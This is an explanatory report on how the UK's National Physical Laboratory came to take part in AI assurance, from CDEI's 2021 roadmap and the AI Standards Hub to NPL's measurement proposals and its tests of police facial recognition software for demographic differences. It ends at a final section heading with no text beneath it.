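# The UK National Physical Laboratory's role in AI assurance

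## Who does what in AI assurance, and where the 2021 roadmap placed NPL

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), in Teddington in south-west London, is the United Kingdom's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. It keeps the country's measurement references and develops its measurement methods. NPL began in 1900 with 22 scientists and engineers, according to its annual report for 2025 (NPL, 2026). It is a government-owned public corporation, and most of its work concerns physical quantities such as time and radiation dose.

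Since 2021, UK governments have tried to build a market in AI assurance, meaning services that measure and evaluate whether an AI system is trustworthy and tell the people who rely on the system what they found. NPL had almost no part in the first plan for that market, but by December 2026 it had a £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement.

Measurement only helps trade or medicine if a gram in one place is the same as a gram in another. NPL therefore maintains the UK's references for the units of the international system (the SI), and other laboratories compare their instruments with them. For example, a commercial laboratory calibrates a factory's scales with weights it has checked against better weights, and so on up to the national reference. If that chain is unbroken and documented, with the uncertainty stated at each link, metrologists call the result traceable. *Institutions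 of innovation*, a profile of NPL by the technology trade association techUK, reports that 190 accredited laboratories take their traceability directly from NPL and its sister laboratories, and that their calibration services reach a further 74,000 organisations.

Hospitals already depend on this work. NPL runs an independent audit of stereotactic radiosurgery, a treatment that aims many narrow beams of radiation at a small tumour. It reports that 20 NHS hospitals have completed the audit. A hospital learns from the audit what dose its machine delivered and where, but the oncologist judges whether that dose was right for the patient.

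NPL calls its references "primary measurement standards", and many of them are physical objects, such as a clock or a calorimeter for proton beams. In AI policy, a measurement standard is a published document that specifies how to measure a property but not what result is acceptable. From here on, "measurement standard" means the document.

### The problem that assurance is meant to solve

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a unit inside the UK government, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* on 8 December 2021. The roadmap has two versions, a short one for decision makers and an extended one with the research behind it.

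Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that flags chest X-rays that may show lung cancer. The developer claims that it finds 94% of cancers, but the hospital cannot easily tell whether that figure is right or whether it would hold for its own patients. CDEI called this the information problem. Somebody has to evaluate the system reliably and consistently before anyone has grounds to trust it. The communication problem can arise even if the developer has good evidence, in a validation file of several hundred pages, because the board, the radiologists and the patients each need that evidence at a different level of detail, and few of them will read the file.

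CDEI distinguished trust from trustworthiness. A hospital misplaces its trust if it buys a poor tool because of a good brochure. It can also turn down a good tool because nobody could show that it worked, and patients then lose the benefit. Assurance should reduce both errors rather than simply increase trust.

CDEI took a template with five elements from the accounting profession. The first is a relationship between three parties: a developer responsible for the tool, an auditor who examines it and a hospital that relies on the result. The second is a subject matter that different people can evaluate consistently, such as the tool's detection rate. The third is a set of suitable criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor compares the findings. The fourth is evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in kind. Ten thousand X-rays of healthy young adults, for example, would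 be a large sample but unsuitable for measuring how often the tool detects disease. The fifth is the auditor's conclusion, which conveys how much assurance the hospital can take from the work.

Assurance relies on measurement to define the criteria and produce the evidence. Before anyone can compare a cancer detection rate with a benchmark, someone must decide what counts as a cancer (a radiologist's opinion or a biopsy result, for example), which images to include in the test, and how to score the doubtful ones.

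### The hospital's purchase, role by role

The developer tests the tool, keeps the records and makes claims to buyers. CDEI thought that in many cases buyers should not rely only on the developer's evidence and claims, because the developer has a commercial interest in a good result.

So the hospital hires an auditor, who might run the tool on new images (performance testing), compare its results for different groups of patients (a bias audit), or check the developer's procedures against the law (a compliance audit). CDEI observed that the AI audits then on sale lacked commonly accepted standards, which made them closer to advisory work and heavily dependent on the auditor's judgement. A developer may also refuse to open its model or data to outsiders for fear of losing trade secrets.

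A certifier makes a narrower statement, that a product or a developer's management system meets a published standard, but other hospitals can rely on the same certificate without paying for their own audits. Because the certificate is only as good as the certifier, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses the competence and impartiality of the organisations that certify, test and inspect. UKAS would never examine the X-ray tool itself. In the short version of the roadmap, CDEI described accreditation as "checking the checkers". The Department for Business and Trade's policy, set out in *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK*, is likewise that certifiers and testers should show their competence by seeking accreditation.

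The standard a certifier uses comes from a standards body, which in the UK is the British Standards Institution (BSI). BSI brings together companies, academics and others to agree the text by consensus, and it represents the UK at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Nearly all standards are voluntary.

A regulator can compel compliance. The X-ray tool's main regulator would be the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which in 2021 was updating its rules on software and AI as a medical device. The Information Commissioner's Office would take an interest in the patient data. CDEI wanted regulators to turn their concerns about AI into requirements that an auditor can check. It expected them to be far stricter with a medical device than with a chatbot that recommends content in a media app.

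All of these bodies can do their jobs well and still rely on a weak measurement. Suppose the tool found 188 of the 200 cancers in the auditor's test, or 94%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90% to 97%, and another laboratory using other images might get 88%. The tool may be unstable, the second set of images may be harder, or the laboratories may have scored doubtful cases differently. A measurement institute can design the test method and find out why two laboratories disagree. It does not certify the tool, and it has no authority to decide whether 90% is good enough.

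That decision stays with the hospital, within any limits the regulator sets. CDEI insisted that, for anything open to dispute, the criteria that matter are those of the party relying on the assurance, or at least ones it has accepted.

BSI, NPL, UKAS and the Office for Product Safety and Standards largely deliver what the government calls the national quality infrastructure. The UK government's *The UK’s National Quality Infrastructure* describes metrology as supplying the references for calibration and testing, which in turn support certification. UKAS has also accredited NPL's standard calibration and testing services, and BSI has registered NPL's quality management system, according to NPL's *Quality*.

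### Why measurement came before thresholds

CDEI wanted a thriving AI assurance industry within five years, by December 2026. Its model was the UK's cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019. It identified six areas for work: demand for assurance, the market of providers, standards, a profession with recognised qualifications, regulation, and independent research. It was particularly concerned about demand, because companies were buying assurance mainly on topics that threatened their reputation. This left room for "ethics washing", where a firm commissions the checks that will make it look good.

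Measurement belongs to the work on standards, which CDEI divided into four kinds.

| Kind of standard | What the document fixes | CDEI's example in 2021 | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Terms and definitions | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology | Developer, auditor and hospital use the same vocabulary |
| Process | How an organisation manages its work | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | The developer has a procedure for rechecking the tool after each update |
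| Measurement | How to measure a property | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on machine learning performance | Every tester calculates the share of missed cancers in the same way |
| Performance | The result a system must reach | None | The tool may miss no more than a set share of cancers |

All three documents in the table were still drafts. The empty cell is there because CDEI thought performance thresholds would probably come only after people had agreed on the measurements, and that universal agreement on some aspects of performance was unlikely ever to come. Acceptable risk varies by use, and some of the disagreement is about values. CDEI therefore put process and measurement standards first.

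CDEI argued for process standards because processes are easier to observe than outcomes. Early sustainability certificates covered farming practices because an inspector can see what a farmer does more easily than how it affects the environment. Similarly, an assessor can check whether a developer has a risk procedure long before anyone can measure the tool's effect on patients. Some process standards are also suited to certification, and CDEI had ISO/IEC 42001 in mind.

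The main example for measurement standards was bias. Researchers had produced so many definitions of bias, and so many software tools to calculate them, that practitioners and auditors had trouble knowing what a given figure measured. Suppose the X-ray tool misses 10% of cancers in women and 6% in men, and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy women and 8% of healthy men. An auditor who compares missed cancers will report a bias against women, while one who compares false alarms will report a bias against men. Both calculations would be correct. If a measurement standard specifies comparing missed cancers for tools of this type, every auditor with these data will report the same gap of four percentage points.

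People can accept that figure and still disagree about what to do. One clinician might use the tool because it outperforms unaided radiologists for both sexes, while another might reject any gap at all. CDEI thought the agreed measure would be useful to both. Regulators or industry bodies could say what gap is tolerable in a given setting, buyers could write a limit into their contracts, and it might become clearer how the Equality Act 2010 applies to such systems. CDEI thought even several incompatible measurement standards would be an improvement, since they would make assurance more transparent where nobody can agree on a threshold.

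Measuring and judging are not cleanly separate. Choosing a standard that counts missed cancers but not false alarms, for example, means deciding which harm matters more. CDEI seems to have recognised this difficulty. It asked for a family of measurement standards, with guidance on where each is appropriate, and warned that standard-setting for AI could not be purely technical because the systems embed value judgements. A measurement institute still has an important role in this work, but it cannot do it without clinicians, lawyers and the people affected.

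### What measurement cannot settle

CDEI acknowledged that a performance test can show that a system meets its requirements, but not that those requirements are right. It said that most accidents involving software result from flawed requirements, and far fewer from errors in coding or testing. The hospital's tool might pass every test for finding lung nodules and still do harm if its specification didn't account for the emergency department's portable X-ray machines, which produce poorer images. Measuring the detection rate more precisely would not help. CDEI proposed carrying out risk and impact assessments alongside the tests, and monitoring systems after deployment, because complex systems tend to drift towards unsafe conditions when nobody maintains them.

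Assurance that is too precise can do harm. If an assessor promises that a system will have no harmful effect on society, when that is at best probable, people who believe the promise may stop taking care. CDEI saw a similar danger in using one objective test of fairness for every context, because a fair distribution of outcomes in marketing is very different from a fair one in medicine. It also objected to certification where no standard exists, since the certificate then reflects only somebody's opinion. These warnings are especially relevant to a metrology institute, because a number from a national laboratory carries more authority than the same number from a vendor.

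Assurance can also fail because of cheating, even in a mature system. CDEI's example was the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed its cars to produce false figures under test. Better instruments in the test hall would not have caught this, because the cars behaved differently there than on the road.

In *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022) doubted the roadmap's comparison of AI assurance with accounting and cyber security, which are narrower fields with settled rules. They also thought CDEI had not accounted for how fast AI develops. Standards take years to write, so newer techniques may overtake them. They pointed out that certification was a distant goal, while firms were already selling assurance. In the meantime, they argued, an assurance provider gives a kind of "implicit accreditation" and in effect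 takes on the risk if the system fails. All of them held posts at Holistic AI, which sells AI risk assessments and which CDEI had used as an example, so they had a commercial interest in how that risk is shared.

Their point about speed is hard to dismiss on other grounds. The one measurement standard CDEI could cite specifies metrics for classification, the sorting of inputs into categories. It suits a tool that sorts X-rays into suspicious and clear, but would be little use for software that drafts the radiologist's report. The objection is weaker against process standards, because a rule that developers must retest after every update applies whatever technique the product uses.

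### NPL's single mention

The text of the extended version mentions NPL once, in the discussion of technical standards. The paragraph lists the members of the national quality infrastructure and notes their Joint Action Plan for emerging technologies, including AI. CDEI's table of key actors has twelve rows, ranging from developers and frontline users to journalists and activists. Standards bodies and accreditation bodies each have a row, but measurement institutes do not. NPL could fit under "research bodies", whose role includes developing assurance tools, but nothing suggests that CDEI had it in mind.

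In the roadmap's closing pages, CDEI announced a forum on accreditation with UKAS, the British Computer Society, the accountants' institute for England and Wales and the Financial Reporting Council, and promised support for a pilot AI Standards Hub. It also called for common measurement standards for bias, and left them to "standards bodies". NPL does not reappear in these pages. The text of the short version never mentions NPL, although CDEI ranked measurement standards among its highest priorities there. *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), the post with which CDEI launched the roadmap, does not mention NPL either.

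The gap is odd in a plan that gave measurement such weight. A plausible explanation is that CDEI thought of measurement standards as texts agreed by committees, and gave little thought to the laboratory work that shows whether a method gives repeatable results. The professions it used as models, accountancy and cyber security, fit this explanation because they developed without much help from a metrology institute.

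The Joint Action Plan might have filled the gap. The government had published it on 22 July 2021, five months before the roadmap, as *Standards for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021). It contains six actions:

- a faster way of writing standards, which BSI calls Flex;
- standards in digital, machine-readable form;
- wider participation, especially by small companies;
- closer coordination with research funders;
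- more awareness of standards among officials;
- attention to standards when government makes policy.

The plan mentions AI as one technology among many, alongside quantum computing, gene editing and self-driving cars. Its scope is also narrower than the roadmap's, as it covers work within the remit of BSI, NPL and UKAS, including their part in international bodies such as ISO, but leaves out global digital standards that other organisations write. A standard on ethical concerns in system design from the engineering institute IEEE, which CDEI presented as a model, would fall outside the plan.

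NPL's own tasks under the plan were mostly about data. It was to write guides and training materials with BSI, UKAS and users to help innovators adopt digital standards. It was also to work on the "Digital SI", a common format for connected devices to exchange measurement data without confusion over units, through an international task group. The UK government expected the format to "help get metrological services ready for artificial intelligence". The plan also described NPL as a leader in frameworks for data quality and as the developer of a digital test rig for face masks that could reduce physical testing.

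Some of this is indirectly relevant to AI assurance, because a model trained on badly documented data is hard to evaluate. But the six actions were meant to prepare measurement services for a world that uses AI. None of them gave NPL the task of measuring AI systems or working out how they should be measured.

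## The AI Standards Hub and government guidance from 2022

NPL got its first formal role in AI assurance five weeks after CDEI published the roadmap. On 12 January 2022, ministers announced a pilot of the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead with support from BSI and NPL. The idea came from the National AI Strategy of September 2021, and CDEI had promised in the roadmap to support it. The UK government's press release, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, explained that assurance needs technical standards because they give organisations a common basis for verifying AI.

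Committees at bodies such as BSI and ISO, not the Hub, write the standards. The Hub helps people find these documents and take part in drafting them. For instance, the developer of the X-ray tool could search the Hub's database for standards on classification performance, see which were still in draft, and comment on one open for consultation.

### Launch, funding and division of work

The Hub launched on 12 October 2022 with an event for 1,024 participants, 916 of them online, and the pilot ran until March 2023. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) puts the government's seed funding at about £1.3 million. The three partners also made substantial contributions in kind.

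The Turing Institute coordinated the work, dealt with the government on the partners' behalf and contributed its research on AI and society. BSI brought its knowledge of how standards committees work. NPL contributed expertise in measurement standards and in ways of measuring confidence in AI. In its announcement, NPL described a larger task, which included building "digital technology standards and quality infrastructure" and providing traceability for AI.

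By the end of the pilot, the database held 346 standards and 869 people had opened accounts. The partners also produced seven e-learning modules and two research reports, and set up a forum that drew 71 people from 25 regulatory bodies. All of this helps people use or influence standards. Taylor and colleagues list no test method or measurement of any AI system among the outputs.

Taylor and colleagues judged the pilot "widely successful", but they had little evidence of its effects. DSIT, the Hub's funder, commissioned the evaluation and ran the survey and participant interviews itself. Only 29 people answered the survey, about 3% of account holders, and people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Most interviewees said they could not judge whether the Hub had affected the adoption of standards.

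The partners said that the pilot's six-month length and uncertain funding afterwards had limited their ability to plan. They wanted DSIT to keep contributing, while DSIT wanted them to find other sources of income and take full ownership.

### What NPL produced for the Hub

Taylor and colleagues present most of the pilot's outputs as joint work, which makes it hard to isolate NPL's share. The work credited to NPL is mostly teaching. On 26 April 2023, four of its staff ran a free three-hour workshop in Birmingham, the AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to measurement and quantifying uncertainties for trustworthy AI*. They began with the different kinds of AI, then discussed what would make a system trustworthy and how to achieve that. NPL scientists also spoke at the AI Standards Hub's webinar *Measuring trustworthiness in AI* on 21 June, where participants could comment on NPL's direction,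 which it was apparently still working out.

The e-learning course *Introduction to Trustworthy AI*, which NPL developed with the Hub, covers similar topics. It teaches the distinction CDEI had drawn between trust and trustworthiness, and explains how third-party organisations can help.

An AI Standards Hub article on uncertainty in machine learning is closer to NPL's traditional work. It describes a clinician whose software turns a lab test into a single number, with guidance to diagnose the disease only if the number is above a threshold. If the threshold is 50 and the software returns 52, the clinician would diagnose the disease. But if the plausible range runs from 45 to 59, the clinician has good reason to order another test first. Metrologists regard a result without a stated uncertainty as incomplete, and the article applies the same rule to the output of an AI system.

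In a post for the AI Standards Hub before the Hub's first summit in March 2025, NPL argued that national metrology institutes should take a leading role in developing tools and standards for AI. It thought the institutes were well placed to help small companies in particular, because they already help such companies with measurement.

In both the workshop notice and the course, NPL described itself as "developing the measurement standards required to enable trustworthy AI". The teaching could prepare people to use such standards, but it does not replace them.

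### The 2022 survey and the portfolio of techniques

During the pilot, CDEI published *Industry Temperature Check* (2022), a report on what was holding companies back from using assurance. It draws on two ministerial roundtables, a symposium with techUK, interviews and an online survey with 41 respondents, and focuses mainly on recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. CDEI wrote the report to guide its own programme, so it contains no tasks for organisations.

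It does identify a measurement problem. Each assurance provider may use different metrics or measurement techniques, so buyers struggle to decide which provider or technique would suit their system. Participants wanted certification or accreditation that would show which providers were good.

CDEI ended its report with a table that matches the most prominent barriers with remedies, such as training, guidance and the Hub's database of standards. The table does not include the inconsistent metrics. CDEI cited the Hub several times but never mentioned NPL, and nothing in the report indicates that NPL advised on it.

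Some of the other barriers came from a lack of awareness, which better test methods would not have fixed. Recruitment firms often assumed that the supplier had already checked a tool, and many did not know that they might have to monitor it themselves. Respondents from the vehicle sector complained that relevant standards were not available, although one public database already listed more than 175.

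Participants had also asked for examples of good practice, and CDEI responded with a portfolio of AI assurance techniques. CDEI announced in *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) that it would develop the portfolio with techUK, and invited companies to submit case studies of methods such as impact assessments and performance tests. The portfolio appeared in 2023.

Organisations submit their own entries, which the portfolio maps to the government's principles for regulating AI. Inclusion is not a government endorsement. For example, the developer of the X-ray tool could submit an account of how it measured missed cancers across several hospitals, which the portfolio might list under safety and fairness. A buyer could learn from the method and ask its own supplier for something similar. But the buyer could not treat the entry as independent evidence that the tool works, because the developer would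 have chosen what to describe.

The portfolio encourages organisations to share and borrow methods but does not require them to measure anything in the same way. In its announcement, CDEI named techUK as its partner and gave NPL no role in the project.

### *Introduction to AI assurance*, February 2024

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) is the most practical of these documents. It is for readers new to the subject, and it recommends five steps:

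- check which existing laws apply, such as data protection and equality law;
- train staff in AI assurance;
- review internal governance, so that problems quickly reach someone who can act on them;
- watch for new guidance from regulators;
- consider taking part in the development of standards.

The guide treats testing as part of measuring, which it separates from evaluating and communicating the results. None of the five steps is to test a system. The guide uses "measure" more loosely than a metrologist would, to include gathering qualitative information and documents about how a system works. It does not discuss traceability or how to state the uncertainty of a test result.

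The guide is firmer about standards. Without them, the government wrote, "we have advice, not assurance". The guide keeps CDEI's four kinds of standard and adds a fifth, for interfaces and system architecture. Its worked example is a bias audit, in which the auditor must decide what "bias" means, how to measure it and how much of it is acceptable. The guide cites the same two ISO/IEC documents, TR 24027 and TS 12791, for both how to measure bias and how much is acceptable. This suggests that the government still had no separate performance standard for bias to cite, more than two years after CDEI had left that cell of its table empty.

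The guide names NPL as a partner in the Hub and as part of the national quality infrastructure. It does not credit NPL with writing or advising on the text, and its example of a research body is the Turing Institute. Any influence NPL had came indirectly through the Hub, whose training the guide recommends.

### The market in 2024

By November 2024, CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit within DSIT. The unit had commissioned an economic analysis of the assurance market, a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) brings the results together.

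DSIT estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance in the UK. They employed about 12,572 people and generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used up in producing it. DSIT projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years.

| Type of supplier | Estimated number of firms |
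|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The headline figure does not measure independent assurance, because AI developers are the largest group and specialised companies account for only about £0.36 billion of the total. DSIT took the rise in specialised companies, from 17 in a 2023 study to 84, as evidence of rapid growth. The market probably grew, but the two counts come from different studies, which may have identified companies differently, and this could explain some of the increase.

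DSIT estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market's turnover, a range so wide that it shows little except that demand was below its potential. Most customers were still buying assurance to protect their reputations, as CDEI had found in 2021. Only 44% of the business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. Nearly all had heard of performance testing (94%), but fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

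Evidence on quality came mainly from other research. DSIT found that the UK had no infrastructure for checking whether assurance products could identify and reduce harms from AI. It cited a study by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, in which about 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. Independent assurers also struggled to access the models they were supposed to assess. This gave developers an advantage, although members of the public in the focus groups did not trust profit-seeking developers to assure their own products.

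DSIT proposed four actions. The first was an online platform for assurance guidance, including a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials. An organisation would use the tool to compare its management practices with a basic set of good ones, not to measure how its AI systems perform. The second was a roadmap for third-party assurance, which DSIT promised by the end of 2024 and published in September 2025 as the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The third was joint work with AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, on new techniques for evaluating and assuring AI.

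NPL appears only in the fourth, a tool to explain how different countries use terms such as "AI assurance" and "AI risk management". DSIT had already started developing it with NPL and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NPL made a real contribution here, whereas the February guide mentioned it only in passing. The work was useful because two laboratories cannot compare their measurements of "robustness" if they define it differently. But although DSIT had found that metrics were poor and a quality infrastructure was missing, it gave the country's measurement institute work on terminology rather than on either problem.

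### From London to Glasgow

The AI Standards Hub held its first global summit in London on 17 and 18 March 2025, with the theme "Advancing AI governance through standards". The second, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, had the theme "Standards, measurement and assurance in practice". NPL calls itself one of the Hub's three lead partners, but the Hub now also names UKAS among the organisations behind it.

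The programme for the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* in Glasgow lists seven speakers from NPL, compared with five from BSI, three from the Turing Institute and two from UKAS. Two of the NPL speakers joined officials from Canada, Singapore and NIST to compare national approaches to testing AI. Others spoke about healthcare and autonomous vehicles.

NPL also ran a workshop on the state of AI assurance with Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. Jacob Pratt of Partnership on AI reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When asked what would increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, for example through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Respondents were interested enough in assurance to attend a workshop on it, so the poll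 is weak evidence about businesses in general, though it agrees with what DSIT found in 2024.

Assurers at the summit said customers mostly wanted checks before deployment, and monitoring afterwards was the service they requested least. If the hospital did the same, it would pay to have the X-ray tool tested before buying it, but not a year later, when the scanners or the patients might have changed.

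In *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, White reports a complaint from Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". In 2021, CDEI had called for measurement standards to provide that guidance.

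## How NPL proposes to measure AI systems, and what it has tested

NPL makes its fullest case for metrology in AI in a position paper, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The paper reports no original measurements. It argues mainly for four practices that metrologists already follow: defining the quantity, tracing the data to known sources, stating the uncertainty, and making the result repeatable by others.

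The quantity to be measured is hard to define. "Accuracy" could mean the share of all X-rays that the hospital's tool classifies correctly, or the share of cancers that it finds. If 5% of the patients have cancer, a tool that clears everybody scores 95% on the first definition and zero on the second. NPL wants metrics to be internationally agreed where possible, but says little about how to choose them.

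AI has no national reference to which results can be traced, so NPL proposes to track the data and processing throughout the system's life. For the X-ray tool, records would link each test image to the machine that took it, and each label to the biopsy or radiologist it came from. NPL could also supply standard data sets and benchmarks made with calibrated instruments. The traceability chain would still be weaker than the one for a factory's scales, because two radiologists may label the same image differently.

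The uncertainty may be in a single output, as in the earlier blood test example, or in a result from testing the tool, such as its detection rate. NPL wants both quantified. It is working on the first kind in QUMPHY, a European project on software that assesses heart health from wearable sensors.

To repeat a result, another laboratory needs the data, software version, settings and scoring rules. It should then get the same answer within the stated uncertainty. National institutes already compare their physical measurements in this way, and NPL thinks their network could help align AI testing between countries.

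NPL acknowledges that it should leave some work to others. Scientific rigour makes metrology institutes slow, and they have far less money and fewer staff than technology companies. NPL thinks ongoing checks that algorithms conform to standards are probably outside the institutes' remit, and it expects most institutes to need partners who understand the social effects of AI. But it intends to sell testing and evaluation, so it would do some of the auditor's work as well as supply methods.

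### The life cycle in Report MS 57

*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024, NPL Report MS 57) gives developers a more detailed plan. DSIT funded the work through the AI Standards Hub. The life cycle has three layers: risk analysis, software engineering and measurement. Developers move back and forth between them until the system is retired.

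In the risk layer, the team estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be, and enters the results in a risk register. One entry for the X-ray tool might be missed cancers on images from portable machines. Levene and colleagues use NIST's risk management framework here, but point out that it does not prescribe particular tests.

In the engineering layer, the team builds and tests the system. Ordinary sorting software that puts two numbers in the wrong order has a bug, but a machine learning model can misclassify some images and still be acceptable, so the basic measurement is the proportion it classifies correctly. The team can also rotate an image and check that the classification stays the same, feed the model corrupted data, or run several versions of an algorithm and investigate where their results differ.

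The team then has to decide whether it has tested enough. For ordinary software it can count the percentage of the code that the tests run, but this is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Some researchers instead count the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate, though Levene and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that this works. They saw more promise in checking which combinations of a few parameters the tests cover. They also want a measure of how closely the test data match the conditions of use, but describe such measures as unfinished.

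The measurement layer turns principles into metrics. Privacy can be scored on security, anonymisation and compliance with data protection law. To measure explainability, the team could have a radiologist try the tool's explanations on real cases, or ask lay people to choose the clearest of several. It could also use a cheaper proxy, such as the number of steps in a decision tree. For fairness, the team could check whether people who differ only in a sensitive attribute get different predictions, or whether the system's predictions harm one group more often than another.

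Levene and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the uncertainty of these metrics, and assume that developers have built that calculation into the system. They left testing the life cycle on a real case as the next step. The life cycle is useful as a checklist, but the report contains no evidence that systems developed this way are more trustworthy.

### The Bushy House meeting

On 21 and 22 October 2025, NPL brought people from government, industry and universities to Bushy House in Teddington to discuss AI metrics and assurance. Wright, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Measure of AI*, summarise the presentations and discussions. Hoffmann, in *Getting the Measure of AI*, a shorter article of the same name by NPL's head of data science and AI, lists the five principles that came out of it:

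- communication, education and standards that people in different professions can use;
- assurance that depends on the system's purpose and the consequences of failure;
- metrics for the whole system and its outcomes;
- transparency, explainability and accountability;
- evaluation throughout the system's life, with traceability and feedback.

Hoffmann presents these principles as the experts' consensus and mentions no disagreements. They are general enough that few people would object to them, and the difficult choices come later, such as which outcomes to count and who pays for continuous evaluation. The third principle is the most demanding for a laboratory. For the X-ray tool, it would mean measuring whether patients are diagnosed sooner, which depends on the radiologists and the appointment system as well as the software.

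### A worked example of uncertainty

As a hypothetical example, suppose a buyer requires at least 88% accuracy, and a classifier is right on 360 of 400 test cases, a measured accuracy of 90%.

The standard error describes how much the measured accuracy would typically vary from one random sample of this size to another. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 87% to 93%. The requirement of 88% falls inside that interval, so the test has not shown whether the classifier meets it.

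If the classifier is instead right on 2,250 of 2,500 cases, the accuracy is still 90%, but the standard error is 0.6 points and the interval runs from about 88.8% to 91.2%. This test does show that the classifier meets the requirement, but it needs more than six times as many cases.

All of this assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the classifier will be used on. If all 2,500 came from one hospital with modern scanners, accuracy at another hospital might be 80%, and the interval would not reflect the difference. Adding more cases from the first hospital would only narrow the interval around a figure that is wrong for the second. Somebody has to find out what the users' cases look like and choose the test cases accordingly.

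### Facial recognition: the 2023 study

NPL has applied much of this approach to police facial recognition. The software scores how similar two faces are, and the police can set the threshold the score must reach for them to count as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but makes the software miss more of the people it should recognise.

The Metropolitan Police obtained Home Office funding for the first study, which also covered South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how NPL had 405 volunteers, who were acting extras and police cadets, walk past the cameras during five live police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. NPL later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Police watchlists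 were far smaller, but NPL needed a long list to produce enough errors to compare the groups.

NPL followed ISO/IEC 19795, a measurement standard for biometric tests, and used two main quantities. The recognition rate is the share of passes by people on the list in which the software identifies them correctly. The false match rate is the share of passes by people not on the list in which the software matches them to someone else.

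NEC's NeoFace software ranked the correct person first in every search with a still photograph. On live video, at the default threshold of 0.6, it recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black women, at 83%. NPL found that none of these differences was statistically significant, although the result for Black women was borderline (p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05).

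At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers. Of these, 22 were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29% of the passes. At 0.64 there were no false matches, but the overall recognition rate fell from 94% to 79%. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, that would mean about one false alert for every 6,000 people passing the camera.

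NPL concluded that the system was equitable at 0.6. One of its criteria was that differences between groups were not statistically significant, which is a lenient test when errors are rare. Only seven volunteers, none of them White, had a false match at 0.6, too few to show whether false match rates differ between groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the same study confirmed that the technology has significant race and sex biases, which police can mitigate by adjusting its settings.

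### The Home Office test

The later test covered the software police officers use to compare a picture, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office commissioned NPL to test the algorithm, made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025.

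For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL reused photographs of 401 volunteers from the first study and about 180,000 custody images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match would be false.

| Threshold | Recognition rate, all | False match rate, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
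|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search with a photograph of a Black woman had a 9.9% chance of returning a false match, compared with 0.1% for a White woman. The first figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.6 points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software recognised 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers, and those differences were also statistically significant.

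A false match in this system harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect because they look similar to another person's photograph. NPL also found that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

NPL measured only the algorithm. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every potential match, and that police never act on the software's result alone. These checks may catch many of the errors, but NPL did not measure how many. The evaluation is therefore incomplete by the standard of the Bushy House principles, which call for measuring the outcomes of the whole system.

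### Who chose the threshold, and who regulates

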